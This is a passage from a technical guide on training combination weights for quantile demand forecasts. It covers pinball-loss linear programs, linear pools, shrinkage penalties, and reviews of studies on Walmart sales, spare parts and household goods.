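The shop should train the weights on data that the individual forecasts have not seen. A flexible model can nearly memorize its training data, so its loss there is close to zero and it would get almost all the weight. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts*, a study of electricity demand, divide the data into four consecutive parts: one for fitting the models, one for choosing their settings, one for the weights and one for the final test. With three years of weekly sales, a shop could do it like this:

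1. Fit each forecasting method on weeks 1 to 78 and choose its settings on weeks 79 to 91.
2. Go through weeks 92 to 130 one at a time. From each, forecast the target quantile of demand over the protection interval, using only earlier data.
3. Find the weights that minimize the total pinball loss of the combined forecast over those weeks.
4. Keep these weights fixed for weeks 131 to 156, and compare the result with equal weights and with the best single forecast.
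5. If the trained weights do better, train them again on weeks 92 to 156, refit every method on all 156 weeks, and forecast the next interval.

If the protection interval is three weeks, the intervals for the last forecasts in step 2 must end by week 130. Otherwise, demand from the test period affects the weights.

Refitting in step 5 has a small drawback. The shop trained the weights on forecasts from shorter histories, so a method that improves a lot with more data may now have too little weight. Refitting the methods regularly during step 2 reduces this problem but takes more computing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues split their data roughly, by whole years, and leave finding the best split to future work.

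Published studies fit weights on periods of very different lengths. Wang and colleagues use 28 days of M5 data for each product–store series. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, use the last 1,800 trading days of a stock index and retrain every day. They forecast the 2.5% quantile because an investor's risk is a fall in the index. About 45 returns are below that quantile in 1,800 days, whereas sales exceed a 95% forecast on only one or two days in 28.

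### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

Before training any weights, the shop has to decide what they apply to. Quantile averaging takes a weighted average of the quantile forecasts. The linear pool takes a weighted average of the forecast probabilities and reads the quantile from the result. The two methods can lead to very different stock levels.

Suppose two demand forecasts are normal with means 100 and 140, both with a standard deviation of 10. Their 95% quantiles are about 116 and 156, so averaging the quantiles with equal weights gives about 136. The 95% quantile of an equally weighted linear pool is about 153. Each forecast contributes half of the pool's probability, and demand above 150 is almost impossible under the lower forecast, so the upper 5% of the pool has to come from the upper 10% of the higher forecast.

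With equal weights, quantile averaging at every level gives a normal distribution with mean 120 and standard deviation 10. The linear pool also has mean 120, but it has two peaks and a standard deviation of about 22, because disagreement between the forecasts adds to its spread. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that, for simple averages in general, the two methods give the same mean and quantile averaging always gives the lower variance.

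Which one is better depends on why the forecasts disagree. The table gives the expected pinball loss at the 95% level if true demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10:

| True mean demand | Stock of 136 (quantile averaging) | Stock of 153 (linear pool) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 120 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 140 | 5.8 | 1.1 |

If one of the forecasts is right and the shop doesn't know which, the linear pool has about half the expected loss of quantile averaging, 1.9 against 3.8. This could happen when the forecasts disagree about whether a promotion will go ahead. If both forecasts are off by similar amounts in opposite directions, true demand is near 120 and quantile averaging is better.

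The linear pool can give a lower stock level than quantile averaging. For two normal forecasts, both with mean 100 and with standard deviations of 10 and 30, the linear pool gives 138 at the 95% level and quantile averaging gives 133. At the 80% level, the linear pool gives 114 and quantile averaging gives 117.

Taylor and Wang compared the two ways of combining forecasts on six stock indices. Many of their 90 forecasting methods produce only two numbers for the tail, so they fitted a flexible distribution to each pair and then averaged the probabilities. With all 90 methods and equal weights, averaging probabilities did better than averaging the tail forecasts directly, because the individual forecasts were generally not extreme enough. With only six methods, the advantage was small.

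For products that sell in ones and twos, quantile averaging can give a forecast of half a unit. Wang and colleagues choose the linear pool for M5 partly because its quantiles are always whole numbers. But the linear pool makes it much harder to find the best weights.

### Quantile averaging as a linear program

With quantile averaging, the best weights are the solution to a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software can solve exactly. Let *q<sub>k,t</sub>* be forecast *k* of the quantile for period *t*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* its weight. Let *u<sub>t</sub>* be the units short in period *t* and *v<sub>t</sub>* the units left over. The program is

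$$\min_{w,u,v}\ \sum_t \bigl(\tau u_t+(1-\tau)v_t\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_t=\sum_k w_k q_{k,t}+u_t-v_t,\quad \sum_k w_k=1,\quad w_k,u_t,v_t\ge 0.$$

The constraints allow a shortage and a leftover in the same period, but this never happens at the optimum, because reducing both by the same amount would keep the equation true and lower the loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent form with a single loss variable for each period.

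If several products share the same weights, each product and period gets its own row, and the loss in each row is divided by the product's scale. In Python:

```
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import linprog

def fit_weights(Q, y, tau, s):
    # Q: one row per product and period, one column per forecast
    # y: demand, s: scale of the product in each row
    n, K = Q.shape
    cost = np.concatenate([np.zeros(K), tau / s, (1 - tau) / s])
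    A = np.block([[Q, np.eye(n), -np.eye(n)],
                  [np.ones((1, K)), np.zeros((1, 2 * n))]])
    return linprog(cost, A_eq=A, b_eq=np.append(y, 1.0)).x[:K]
```

The function *linprog* keeps all variables non-negative by default. For more than a few thousand rows, the matrix should be a sparse one.

The usual solvers stop at a corner of the set of allowed solutions. With *K* forecasts there are *K* − 1 free weights, and at a corner each of them corresponds either to a forecast with zero weight or to a period in which the combined forecast exactly equals demand. However long the weight-fitting period is, the combined forecast therefore exactly matches demand in only a few periods. The other periods affect the weights only by determining which periods those are.

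### Searching for weights in a linear pool

A linear pool of count forecasts does not lead to a linear program. Take a target level of 80% and two forecasts for a slow product over two weeks. Both give zero demand a probability of 50% in each week. They divide the other 50% as follows:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 50% on one unit | 40% on one unit, 10% on eight |
| Forecast B | 20% on one unit, 30% on two | 10% on one unit, 40% on eight |

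Demand turns out to be two units in week 1 and one unit in week 2. The stock in each week is the smallest number that the pool gives at least an 80% probability of being enough. As the weight on A rises, the pooled probability of needing at most one unit rises too. It reaches 80% at a weight of 1/3 in week 1 and at 2/3 in week 2:

| Weight on A | Stock in week 1 | Stock in week 2 | Total pinball loss |
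|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 2 | 8 | 1.4 |
| From 1/3 to 2/3 | 1 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 2/3 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The loss is a step function of the weight, flat within each step, so methods that follow the slope can't make progress. It also rises before it falls, so it is not convex. A search that started at a weight of 0.2 and accepted only improvements would have to jump past 2/3 to find a better weight.

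In this example, the linear pool with equal weights does worse than either forecast alone. This can't happen with quantile averaging, because the pinball loss is convex in the forecast, so the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. Averaging the quantiles here means stocking 1.5 and 4.5 units, with a total loss of 1.1, exactly halfway between 0.8 and 1.4. (The shop would still have to round these numbers.)

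Wang and colleagues use a heuristic called particle swarm optimization. It moves many candidate sets of weights around at once, each toward the best points that the group has found so far. It doesn't need the slope of the loss, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best weights. For two forecasts, a shop can try every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Wang and colleagues combine nine methods, so even steps of 0.1 would give 43,758 combinations of weights for each series.

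Scores for the whole distribution are easier to optimize. The discrete ranked probability score squares the gaps between the pooled cumulative probabilities and the outcome. Those probabilities are linear in the weights, so the score is a smooth convex function of the weights. A shop can therefore train a linear pool on this score reliably, but the weights will be optimized for the whole distribution rather than for the high quantile used to set stock.

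### Constraints and an intercept

Most studies require weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. These constraints are necessary for the linear pool, because otherwise the result may not be a probability distribution, but they are optional for quantile averaging. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) note in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* that the constraints keep the combined forecast within the range of the individual ones, which makes it more stable and easier to interpret.

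Without them, the weights can become extreme when two forecasts are nearly the same. Suppose two forecasts were always within a few units of each other in the weight-fitting period, and weights of 3 and −2 gave the lowest loss. If the forecasts are 100 and 104, the combination is 92. If a promotion then changes them to 100 and 120, the combination is 60.

But the constraints also prevent the combination from correcting an error that all the forecasts share. If the forecasts are 14 and 20 units and the true 90% quantile is 25, no weighted average of them can reach it. Trapero and colleagues therefore don't require their two weights to sum to one. They combine two estimates of the safety stock for the same point forecast, one from a smoothed histogram of past errors and the other from GARCH, a model in which the variance of the errors depends on recent errors. If both estimates are 10% too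 small, two weights that sum to about 1.11 correct them.

Another option is to keep the constraints and add an intercept, a constant number of units. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) does this in a method based on squared error. With the pinball loss, a free intercept also brings coverage in the weight-fitting period close to τ, by Koenker's condition for quantile regression. Because an intercept of five units would be negligible for a detergent but far too large for a stain-remover pen, products that share weights should share an intercept expressed as a multiple of each product's scale.

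Trapero and colleagues considered training the weights on coverage, by maximizing the p-value of Christoffersen's test. They chose the pinball loss because it compares forecasts with each other, while the test evaluates each one separately. The pinball loss is also safer, because even a useless forecast can have perfect coverage.

A shop may also want to know whether a second forecast adds anything. Giacomini and Komunjer (2005), in *Evaluation and combination of conditional quantile forecasts*, developed a test for this based on the pinball loss. One forecast "encompasses" another if the best combination of the two gives the second no weight. If the test rejects encompassing in both directions, that supports combining the forecasts.

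### Weights for several levels

Some firms need several quantiles of the same product's demand, for example when two warehouses have different service targets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give two versions of the linear program, one with the same weights for all quantile levels and one with separate weights for each level. Separate weights are more flexible but can make the quantiles cross. Suppose forecast A gives a 90% quantile of 100 and a 95% quantile of 110, while forecast B gives 130 and 150. If training puts all the weight on B at the 90% level and all of it on A at the 95% level, the combined 95% quantile is 110, which is below the combined 90% quantile of 130.

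*CRPS Learning* (2021) shows that the combined quantiles can't cross if the weights are the same at every level and none of the individual forecasts cross. It also recommends sorting the combined quantiles. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, mentions training all levels together instead, with constraints that rule out crossing. Both works note that sorting never increases the pinball loss.

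That guarantee applies to the total loss over all the levels. In the example, sorting swaps the two forecasts, so the 90% quantile becomes 110 and the 95% quantile becomes 130. If demand is 120, the total loss falls from 10.5 to 9.5, but the loss at the 90% level rises from 1 to 9. A firm that stocks only to the 90% level would have been better off with the unsorted forecast in that period. Such a firm has no reason to sort, since it uses a single quantile and crossing requires at least two.

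### How unstable trained weights are

The ten weeks of demand from the start of this section show that the data may do little to determine the weights. At the 90% level, every weight on forecast A from 0 to 5/6 gives the same total loss of 8. These weights produce combined forecasts from 15 to 20 units. Raising the combined forecast by one unit within this range adds 0.1 to the loss in each of nine weeks and subtracts 0.9 in the week with demand of 20, so the total doesn't change. A simplex solver will return either 0 or 5/6, depending on how it runs.

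One more week of data gives a single best weight, but that weight depends heavily on the week's demand. If demand is 14, the best weight on A is 5/6 and the shop stocks 15 units. If demand is 18, the best weight is 1/3 and the shop stocks 18. Raising the demand of 20 to 40 changes neither weight, because it adds 18 to the total loss of every combination and leaves the differences between them the same. This protects the weights from a typing error or a single bulk order, but it also means that they do not reflect how large the worst shortages were.

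The loss is exactly flat here because 10% of ten weeks is exactly one week. Over longer periods it is usually not flat, but the weights can still be far from the best ones. Suppose weekly demand is normal with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, so that the 95% quantile is about 664, and the shop has two constant forecasts that are 60 units apart. It trains one weight on 52 independent weeks. If the forecasts are 634 and 694, the best weight is one half, but the trained weight is 0 or 1 about 30% of the time. The table gives the expected loss above the minimum of 10.3:

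| Forecasts | Best weight on the lower forecast | Equal weights | Trained on 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 634 and 694 | 1/2 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 664 and 724 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 604 and 664 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

With a year of weekly data for one product, training the weights raises the loss when equal weights are best by about as much as it lowers the loss when one forecast is clearly better.

A study of oil prices found a similar pattern in real data. Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis (2026), in *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, combined a model that they estimate separately for each quantile level with a model in which volatility changes over time. For each level and forecast horizon, they trained one weight on the last 75 months. The table shows the average loss from 2008 to 2025 relative to the volatility model alone, for two versions that use different uncertainty indices,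 so values below 1 are improvements:

| | 10% level, macroeconomic index | 10% level, financial index | 90% level, macroeconomic index | 90% level, financial index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half weight on each model | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Trained weight | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

At the 10% level, the quantile model was much better than the volatility model, and training the weights helped. At the 90% level, weights near one half were usually best with the financial index, and training made the forecasts slightly worse. Bjørnland and colleagues suggest that aggressive optimization can overfit the upper tail. A correct 90% forecast would be exceeded only about seven or eight times in 75 months.

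When the weight-fitting period has no exceedances, the lowest forecast has the smallest loss, just as it does when a shop compares single forecasts, so training gives it all the weight. Wang and colleagues met an extreme case in M5, where 1,587 of the 30,490 series had no sales in the 28 days used to train the weights. They dropped these series because methods that lean toward zero would get too much weight. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a shop still has to stock those products. It could use equal weights for them, and should probably do the same for any product with no exceedances in the weight-fitting period.

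### Making the weights more stable

More training data would reduce the extra loss. In the example with normal demand and forecasts of 634 and 694, training on four years instead of one would cut it from 0.24 to about 0.10. But old data may come from a time when the forecasts behaved differently. When Taylor and Wang halved their window from 1,800 to 900 days, every combination method they tried gave better results. This isn't clear evidence for short weight-fitting periods, because they also halved the window for the individual forecasts, which may explain the improvement. Also, 900 days still include more than 20 returns beyond the quantile. With weekly demand and a 95% forecast, it would take more than eight years to see demand exceed the forecast that many times.

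A compromise is to keep the old data but give it less weight, as in *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights*, which tries a range of discount rates. In the linear program, discounting only changes the coefficients of the objective. It also reduces the effective sample size. If each week counts 5% less than the one after it, even an endless history is equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted weeks, which contain about two exceedances of a 95% forecast.

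For a retailer, sharing weights across products is usually the better way to get more data. If twenty independent products like the one above share a single weight, the extra loss from training falls from 0.24 to about 0.02. The gain is smaller when the products' demand moves together. The shop should train the shared weight on the scaled loss and share it only among similar products, because the compromise weight of one half suited neither the detergent nor the pen.

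#### Shrinking toward equal weights

Another approach is to move the trained weights toward equal weights. Taylor and Wang add a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\sum_k w_k^2,$$

which is known as a ridge penalty. In ordinary regression, it pulls coefficients toward zero. When the weights have to sum to one, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so the penalty pulls them toward equal weights instead. The other common penalty, the lasso, adds up the absolute values of the weights. It has no effect here, since for non-negative weights that sum to one the total is always one.

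In the example with ten weeks of demand, any positive λ makes the weight on A exactly one half, because all weights from 0 to 5/6 have the same loss. With the eleventh week, the weight on A becomes:

| Penalty λ | Eleventh demand is 14 | Eleventh demand is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

A small penalty changes the weight a lot after the low demand but not at all after the high one. After the high demand, moving the weight from 1/3 toward one half would put the forecast below 18 and cause a shortage, and at the 90% level each unit short costs nine times as much as a unit left over. Weights determined by a recent exceedance therefore change only under a much larger penalty.

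Trained weights can be shrunk toward equal weights in several ways. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) credits Diebold and Shin with penalties that do this during training, including versions that drop some forecasts before shrinking the rest. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) trains the weights first and then takes a weighted average of the trained and equal weights, which is easier to add to an existing system. Both papers deal mainly with errors around a point forecast, but the same steps work with the pinball loss.

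The target of the shrinkage doesn't have to be equal weights. Su and colleagues penalize the squared distance from a set of prior weights *s<sub>k</sub>*, or use the entropy penalty

$$\sum_k s_k\log\frac{1}{w_k},$$

which grows without limit as a weight approaches zero, so no forecast with a positive prior weight drops out completely. They combine point forecasts and minimize a measure of disagreement between the current forecasts, so their results say nothing about high quantiles. The penalty is still useful for a shop with many products. It can train one set of weights for a whole category and use it as the prior for each product, so that a product departs from the category's weights only when its own data give a strong reason.

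Taylor and Wang choose λ using the last quarter of their weight-fitting data. With the 39 weeks in the example split, a quarter is about ten weeks, and a product's demand would exceed a 95% forecast 0.5 times on average in that period. A shop should therefore choose one λ for many products together.

#### Fewer weights

It also helps to have fewer weights to train. Taylor and Wang's full set of 90 methods requires 178 free weights, 89 for the quantile and 89 for a second number that describes the average loss beyond it. They repeated the study with smaller sets of 27, 14 and 6 methods. The table shows the percentage improvement over a simple benchmark, averaged over five scores and six stock indices, with 900-day windows:

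| Number of methods | Equal weights | Trained weights | Trained weights with ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| 27 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| 14 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| 6 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 17.1 |

Trained weights did best with six methods, where their advantage over equal weights was also largest. Taylor and Wang chose the smaller sets by judgment, aiming for variety and accuracy, and left out some methods they knew were less accurate, so part of the gain may come from hindsight. The penalty helped with 27 and 14 methods but not with 90, where it should have been most useful.

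Instead of removing forecasts, a shop can calculate all the weights from a single parameter. One of Taylor and Wang's methods makes each weight proportional to

$$\exp(-\lambda\times\text{past total loss of forecast }k).$$

If λ is zero, the weights are equal, and if it is very large, all the weight goes to the forecast with the best record. In the example with eleven weeks and λ = 0.1, the weight on A is 0.49 if the last demand was 14 and 0.39 if it was 18. In Taylor and Wang's tests with 900-day windows, this weighting did as well as separately trained weights when combining 90 methods and slightly better with smaller sets. Bjørnland and colleagues used an even simpler rule with no parameter, which makes two models' weights inversely proportional to their recent losses, so losses of 8 and 12 give weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Such weights rarely move far from one half, and on average the results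 were almost the same as with equal weights.

#### Training on neighboring levels

A shop that needs the 95% quantile can also train one set of weights on the total pinball loss at several levels, for example 80%, 90% and 95%. In a year of weekly data, demand exceeds a correct 95% forecast 2.6 times on average, a 90% forecast 5.2 times and an 80% forecast 10.4 times. The lower levels make the weights more stable, and using the same weights at every level keeps the quantiles from crossing. Without adjustment, the 80% level would dominate the total, since for normal demand its smallest expected loss is 2.7 times that at the 95% level. Dividing the loss at each level by the loss of a simple benchmark at the same level corrects this.

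This works only if the best weights are similar at all the levels. In the oil price study, they differed between the 10% and 90% levels. With the financial index, the best weight on the quantile model was 1 for seven of the twelve horizons at the 10% level, but close to one half for horizons of more than four months at the 90% level. The weights should differ less between levels as close as 90% and 95%, though a method that gets the length of the tail wrong can be good at one and bad at the other. A shop with enough products can check by training the weights separately at each level on the pooled data and comparing them.

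## How weights trained on the loss have performed

The clearest comparisons between trained and equal weights use Walmart's daily sales. Training the weights on inventory cost lowered that cost by 0.3% to 2.4%. Gains were larger when some of the combined forecasts were poor, since equal weighting gives them as much weight as the good ones. On aircraft spare parts, training the weights on six months of data raised the cost at the 95% level.

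### Safety stock for household goods

Trapero and colleagues tested their combination of two safety-stock estimates, the smoothed histogram and GARCH, on the 229 household and personal care products. They split each product's 173 weeks into four parts of about 43 weeks. They fitted the point forecast on the first, the two safety-stock estimates on the second and the weights on the third, and tested on the last. They compared the trained weights with each estimate alone, with equal weights and with a constant normal safety stock.

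With a lead time of one week, the trained weights had the lowest pinball loss at all four levels tested (85%, 90%, 95% and 99%). With a lead time of four weeks, they had the lowest loss up to the 95% level, but GARCH alone did better at 99%. At one week, the trained weights left the fewest units short and, up to the 95% level, required the smallest stock. At four weeks, they reached about the same service level as equal weights with substantially less stock.

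The weak result at 99% probably comes from the short period used to fit the weights. In 43 weeks, demand exceeds a correct 99% forecast 0.43 times on average, and for about 65% of products it never does. The loss is therefore lowest when the forecast covers nearly every week in the period, so one or two weeks of unusually high demand determine the weights. If errors are independent, a new week's error exceeds the largest of the previous 43 with probability 1/44, or 2.3%, so a product with safety stock set at that largest error would run out about twice as often as planned. The problem is worse with a four-week lead time, because 43 weeks contain only about ten separate four-week intervals. GARCH estimates a standard deviation from all the weeks and multiplies it by 2.33, the normal value for 99%. This works best for four-week totals, which are closer to normal than single weeks.

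The comparison with equal weights is also not quite even, because the two trained weights could sum to any number, while equal weights always sum to one. At a lead time of one week, every method fell short of its target service level, and only the trained weights could correct such an error. A shop could make the same correction using GARCH alone, by multiplying the safety stock by a trained factor. Trapero and colleagues didn't test this, so it is unclear how much the second estimate adds.

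They give the losses for the real products only as charts, but they print numbers for one simulated case. Demand in it depends on the previous week's demand and has skewed noise, and the lead time is four weeks. Each of the 100 simulated series has 500 observations, so 125 of them go to the weights:

| Quantile level | Smoothed histogram | GARCH | Equal weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
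| 85% | 11.65 | 10.15 | 10.56 | 10.08 |
| 90% | 9.29 | 7.68 | 8.00 | 7.56 |
| 95% | 6.31 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.63 |
| 99% | 2.93 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.62 |

The original has the 90% and 95% labels swapped, which looks like a misprint. As printed, every method would have a lower loss at 90% than at both 85% and 95%. Correct forecasts can't produce this pattern, because the lowest achievable loss is a concave function of the quantile level.

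The trained weights beat equal weights by 5% to 7% here, mostly by giving less weight to the histogram, which is the worse estimate at every level. They beat GARCH alone by only 1% to 2% up to the 95% level and did 7% worse at 99%. In other simulations with normal noise and a lead time of one week, GARCH alone had a lower average loss than the trained weights throughout.

### Daily sales at Walmart

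Wang and colleagues combined nine forecasting methods for 28,903 product–store series from M5. Each series had its own weights, trained on 28 days and tested on the next 28. In their simulation a leftover unit cost 1 and a missing unit cost 4, 9 or 19, for critical ratios of 80%, 90% and 95%. The table gives the total cost in the test period divided by total sales:

| | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
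| Average of the nine single methods | 1.641 | 2.339 | 3.108 |
| Best single method | 1.551 | 2.174 | 2.891 |
| Equal weights | 1.522 | 2.168 | 2.863 |
| Weights trained on cost | 1.517 | 2.146 | 2.826 |
| Weights trained on the discrete ranked probability score | 1.550 | 2.194 | 2.909 |
| Weights trained on an upper-tail likelihood | 1.675 | 2.464 | 3.266 |

With equal weights, the cost was 7% to 8% below the average of the single methods. Training the weights on cost lowered it by another 0.3% at the 80% level, 1.0% at 90% and 1.3% at 95%. A retailer with holding and shortage costs of $1 million a year at the 95% level would save about $13,000 by training, but would have to run a heuristic search for every series. Equal weights also beat the best single method at each level, which was a Poisson model at 80% and exponential smoothing at 90% and 95%. A retailer could not have known in advance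 which method would be best.

These gains may be noise, since all the series share the same 28 test days and Wang and colleagues give no interval for the differences. The rankings did hold across product types, though, from fast sellers to those that sell intermittently.

Training on the discrete ranked probability score lowered that score by 10% compared with equal weights, from 1.124 to 1.014, but raised the cost by 1.2% to 1.8%. The conflict between fitting the whole distribution and fitting the target quantile therefore also occurs in real sales data.

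The weights trained on the upper tail had the highest cost of all the combinations, 10% to 14% above equal weights. Their score is the censored likelihood. When demand is in the tail, above the 90% quantile, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the exact number of units. Otherwise, it is the logarithm of the total probability below the tail. If a forecast is correct, demand falls in its tail on about 2.8 of 28 days, so the weights depend on how much probability each method gave to two or three particular sales figures.

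Wang and colleagues set the boundary of the tail at the 90% quantile of the forecast distributions, which may cause a further problem. If the boundary moves with the forecast being scored, a forecast whose boundary lies above every day's demand gets ln 0.9, or −0.11, each day. A correct forecast averages −0.33 at best, because one day in ten falls in the tail and scores ln 0.1 or less. Training would then favor forecasts that are too high, and the shop would hold too much stock. Using the same fixed boundary for all forecasts avoids this.

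### Less stock and more shortages

The weights trained on cost missed the 95% service target in this study. Wang and colleagues explain that the trained combination saves money by reducing stock. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* has figures that show how this works. It repeats the Walmart comparison with four methods, two based on count distributions and two that resample past demand. Training on cost beat equal weights by 0.7%, 1.8% and 2.4% at the three levels. At 95%, the two combinations compare like this:

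| | Units left over | Units short | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 91.4 | 1.75 | 124.5 |
| Weights trained on cost | 77.6 | 2.31 | 121.6 |

The trained weights reduced leftover units by 15% and increased units short by 33%. They saved 13.7 in holding cost and added 10.8 in shortage cost. Total cost fell on data the weights had not seen, so part of the reduction in stock was justified. But fitting the weights on 28 days also pushes stock down, because for many series that period contains no exceedance.

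The result is good for a firm that derived its 95% target from known costs, because the trained weights save more money than the extra shortages cost. For a firm that set the target without knowing the cost of a shortage, the combination simply misses the target.

#### Wrong unit costs

In the table, the trained weights result in 13.7 fewer leftover units and 0.57 more missing units, so they are cheaper as long as a missing unit costs less than about 24 times as much as a leftover one. They were trained for a cost ratio of 19.

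The multi-objective study tests this by keeping the stock decisions fixed and changing the true shortage cost by up to 20% up or down. At the 95% level, the stock from the trained weights costs 4.3% less than the stock from equal weights if the true shortage cost is 15.2, and 0.6% less if it is 22.8. The study concludes that moderate errors in the unit costs do little harm, which is right for errors of this size. But changing the shortage cost from 15.2 to 22.8 moves the critical ratio only from 93.8% to 95.8%, and a firm that counts the lost sale but forgets lost customers could be wrong by a factor of two. If the true shortage cost were 38, the stock from the trained weights would cost 5% more than the stock from equal weights.

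For equal weights at the 90% level, the study reports 8.04 units short, the same figure as at 80%. The cost of 93.9 and the 60.4 units left over imply about 3.7 units short, so 8.04 looks like a copying error. In the test with wrong costs, the results for weights trained on the discrete ranked probability score imply a cost of about 135 at the 95% level with the original unit costs, but the main table has 124.9.

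The length of the weight-fitting period is also uncertain. The study reports 56 days, but it was probably 28. The study drops the same 1,587 series for having no sales in that period as Wang and colleagues dropped for their 28 days, and fewer series should go without a sale over a period twice as long.

### Several objectives at once

The multi-objective method tries to keep the saving in cost without making the rest of the forecast distribution worse. Here are four candidate sets of weights, with invented scores on the weight-fitting period:

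| Candidate | Discrete ranked probability score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 100 |
| B | 1.20 | 92 |
| C | 1.12 | 94 |
| D | 1.25 | 95 |

B is better than D on both measures, so there is no reason to choose D. The other three form the Pareto set, meaning that none of them is better than another on both measures. Training on cost alone would pick B, and training on the distribution score alone would pick A.

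A genetic algorithm called NSGA-III searches for the Pareto set. It combines and changes a starting population of weight vectors over many generations, keeping the candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective and spreading them out along the set. To choose one, the method rescales each objective to run from 0 for the best candidate in the set to 1 for the worst, and takes the candidate closest to zero on all of them. In the example, A is at (0, 1), B at (1, 0) and C at (0.2, 0.25), so the method chooses C, which is only a little worse than the best candidate on each objective.

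The study tries two versions. One balances the distribution score against total cost, and the other replaces total cost with two separate objectives, units left over and units short. It tests them on the Walmart series and on 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts, with 72 months of data for the forecasts, six for the weights and six for the test. The table gives the cost of each combination relative to equal weights:

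| Weights trained on | Walmart 80% | Walmart 90% | Walmart 95% | Parts 80% | Parts 90% | Parts 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.7% | −1.8% | −2.4% | −9.2% | −1.0% | +2.4% |
| Distribution score | −0.2% | −0.1% | +0.2% | +2.0% | +1.0% | −0.1% |
| Distribution score and cost | −0.3% | −1.7% | −1.8% | −4.4% | −0.7% | +1.3% |
| Distribution score, units left over, units short | +0.3% | −1.6% | −2.1% | −3.8% | −0.8% | +1.1% |

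On the Walmart series, the multi-objective weights kept most of the saving at 90% and 95%. At 80%, the Poisson model alone did better than every combination, and its cost was 1.6% lower than that of equal weights.

The large gain on the spare parts at the 80% level is weak evidence of better forecasting. Most parts have no demand in most months, so stocking almost nothing costs least. The method with the lowest cost at that level left 0.2 units over and 7.6 units short. Training moved the combination toward that method, and the 9.2% gain comes mainly from not stocking parts.

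At 95%, where the parts need stock, weights trained on cost did worse than equal weights, at 135.9 against 132.7. The trained weights resulted in 35% fewer leftover units and 27% more units short. In six months of fitting data, demand for a part is expected to exceed a correct 95% forecast 0.3 times, and if demand is independent from month to month, it never exceeds the forecast for at least 73% of parts. The multi-objective weights also did worse than equal weights, by about half as much.

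#### The rest of the distribution

Weights trained on cost at one level can forecast the other quantiles poorly. In the multi-objective study's Walmart results, the cost-trained weights had a distribution score (lower is better) of 1.20 at the 80% level, 1.67 at 90% and 1.75 at 95%. Equal weights scored 1.19, and the multi-objective weights scored between 1.12 and 1.14. A firm that also used the 95% combination for other decisions, such as planning for ordinary weeks, would have a much worse forecast than with equal weights.

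Damage this large is hard to believe, though, because the discrete ranked probability score is convex in the forecast probabilities, so for any one series a linear pool can't score worse than the worst method in it. The worst of the four methods averaged 1.34. For the pool to average 1.75, the weights would have to favor, series by series, a method that did badly on that series. In Wang and colleagues' earlier experiment, with nine methods, the cost-trained weights scored between 1.115 and 1.133, about the same as the 1.124 for equal weights. On the spare parts, scores were 4% to 7% worse. Some loss of quality elsewhere in the distribution is likely, but an increase of nearly 50% in the score is probably not typical.

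On the Walmart data, the multi-objective weights had a better distribution score in the test than the 1.16 reached by weights trained on that score alone. The single-objective weights must have been better in the weight-fitting period, so they probably fitted its noise. Similarly, an alternative rule for choosing from the Pareto set led to a lower test cost than training on cost alone at the 90% and 95% levels, with 121.4 against 121.6 at 95%. Adding a second objective seems to stabilize the weights as a penalty does. These differences are small, and the study compares the two selection rules on the same test period as its main results.

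### Weights from a scaled loss across all products

The Walmart and spare-parts experiments above use unscaled objectives, which makes no difference because every series has its own weights. Scaling matters when the weights are learned jointly across products. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2022) does this by training one model that takes a product's sales history and returns a weight for each of twelve forecasting methods.

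The model is XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees. One version takes nine features of the sales history as inputs, including the average gap between sales, the share of zeros, and how long the product has gone without a sale. The other takes the 66 pairwise differences between the twelve point forecasts. To get quantiles, Li and colleagues add a quantile of each method's past errors to its point forecast.

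The model minimizes the weighted sum of each method's own scaled pinball loss across all products. Without the scaling, the fastest sellers would largely determine which features matter. Li and colleagues train the model separately for the 75%, 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5% levels.

This sum differs from the loss of the combined forecast. Suppose demand is 120 and two 95% forecasts are 100 and 140. Their losses are 19 and 1, so the sum is lowest with all the weight on the higher forecast. But the average of the two forecasts is 120, which has no loss. The sum is never lower than the loss of the combined forecast, so reducing it is still worthwhile. However, it doesn't account for errors cancelling out, which is one of the main reasons to combine forecasts. For a single product, the sum is always lowest with all the weight on one method. The model spreads its weights only because the features don't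 determine for certain which method will be best.

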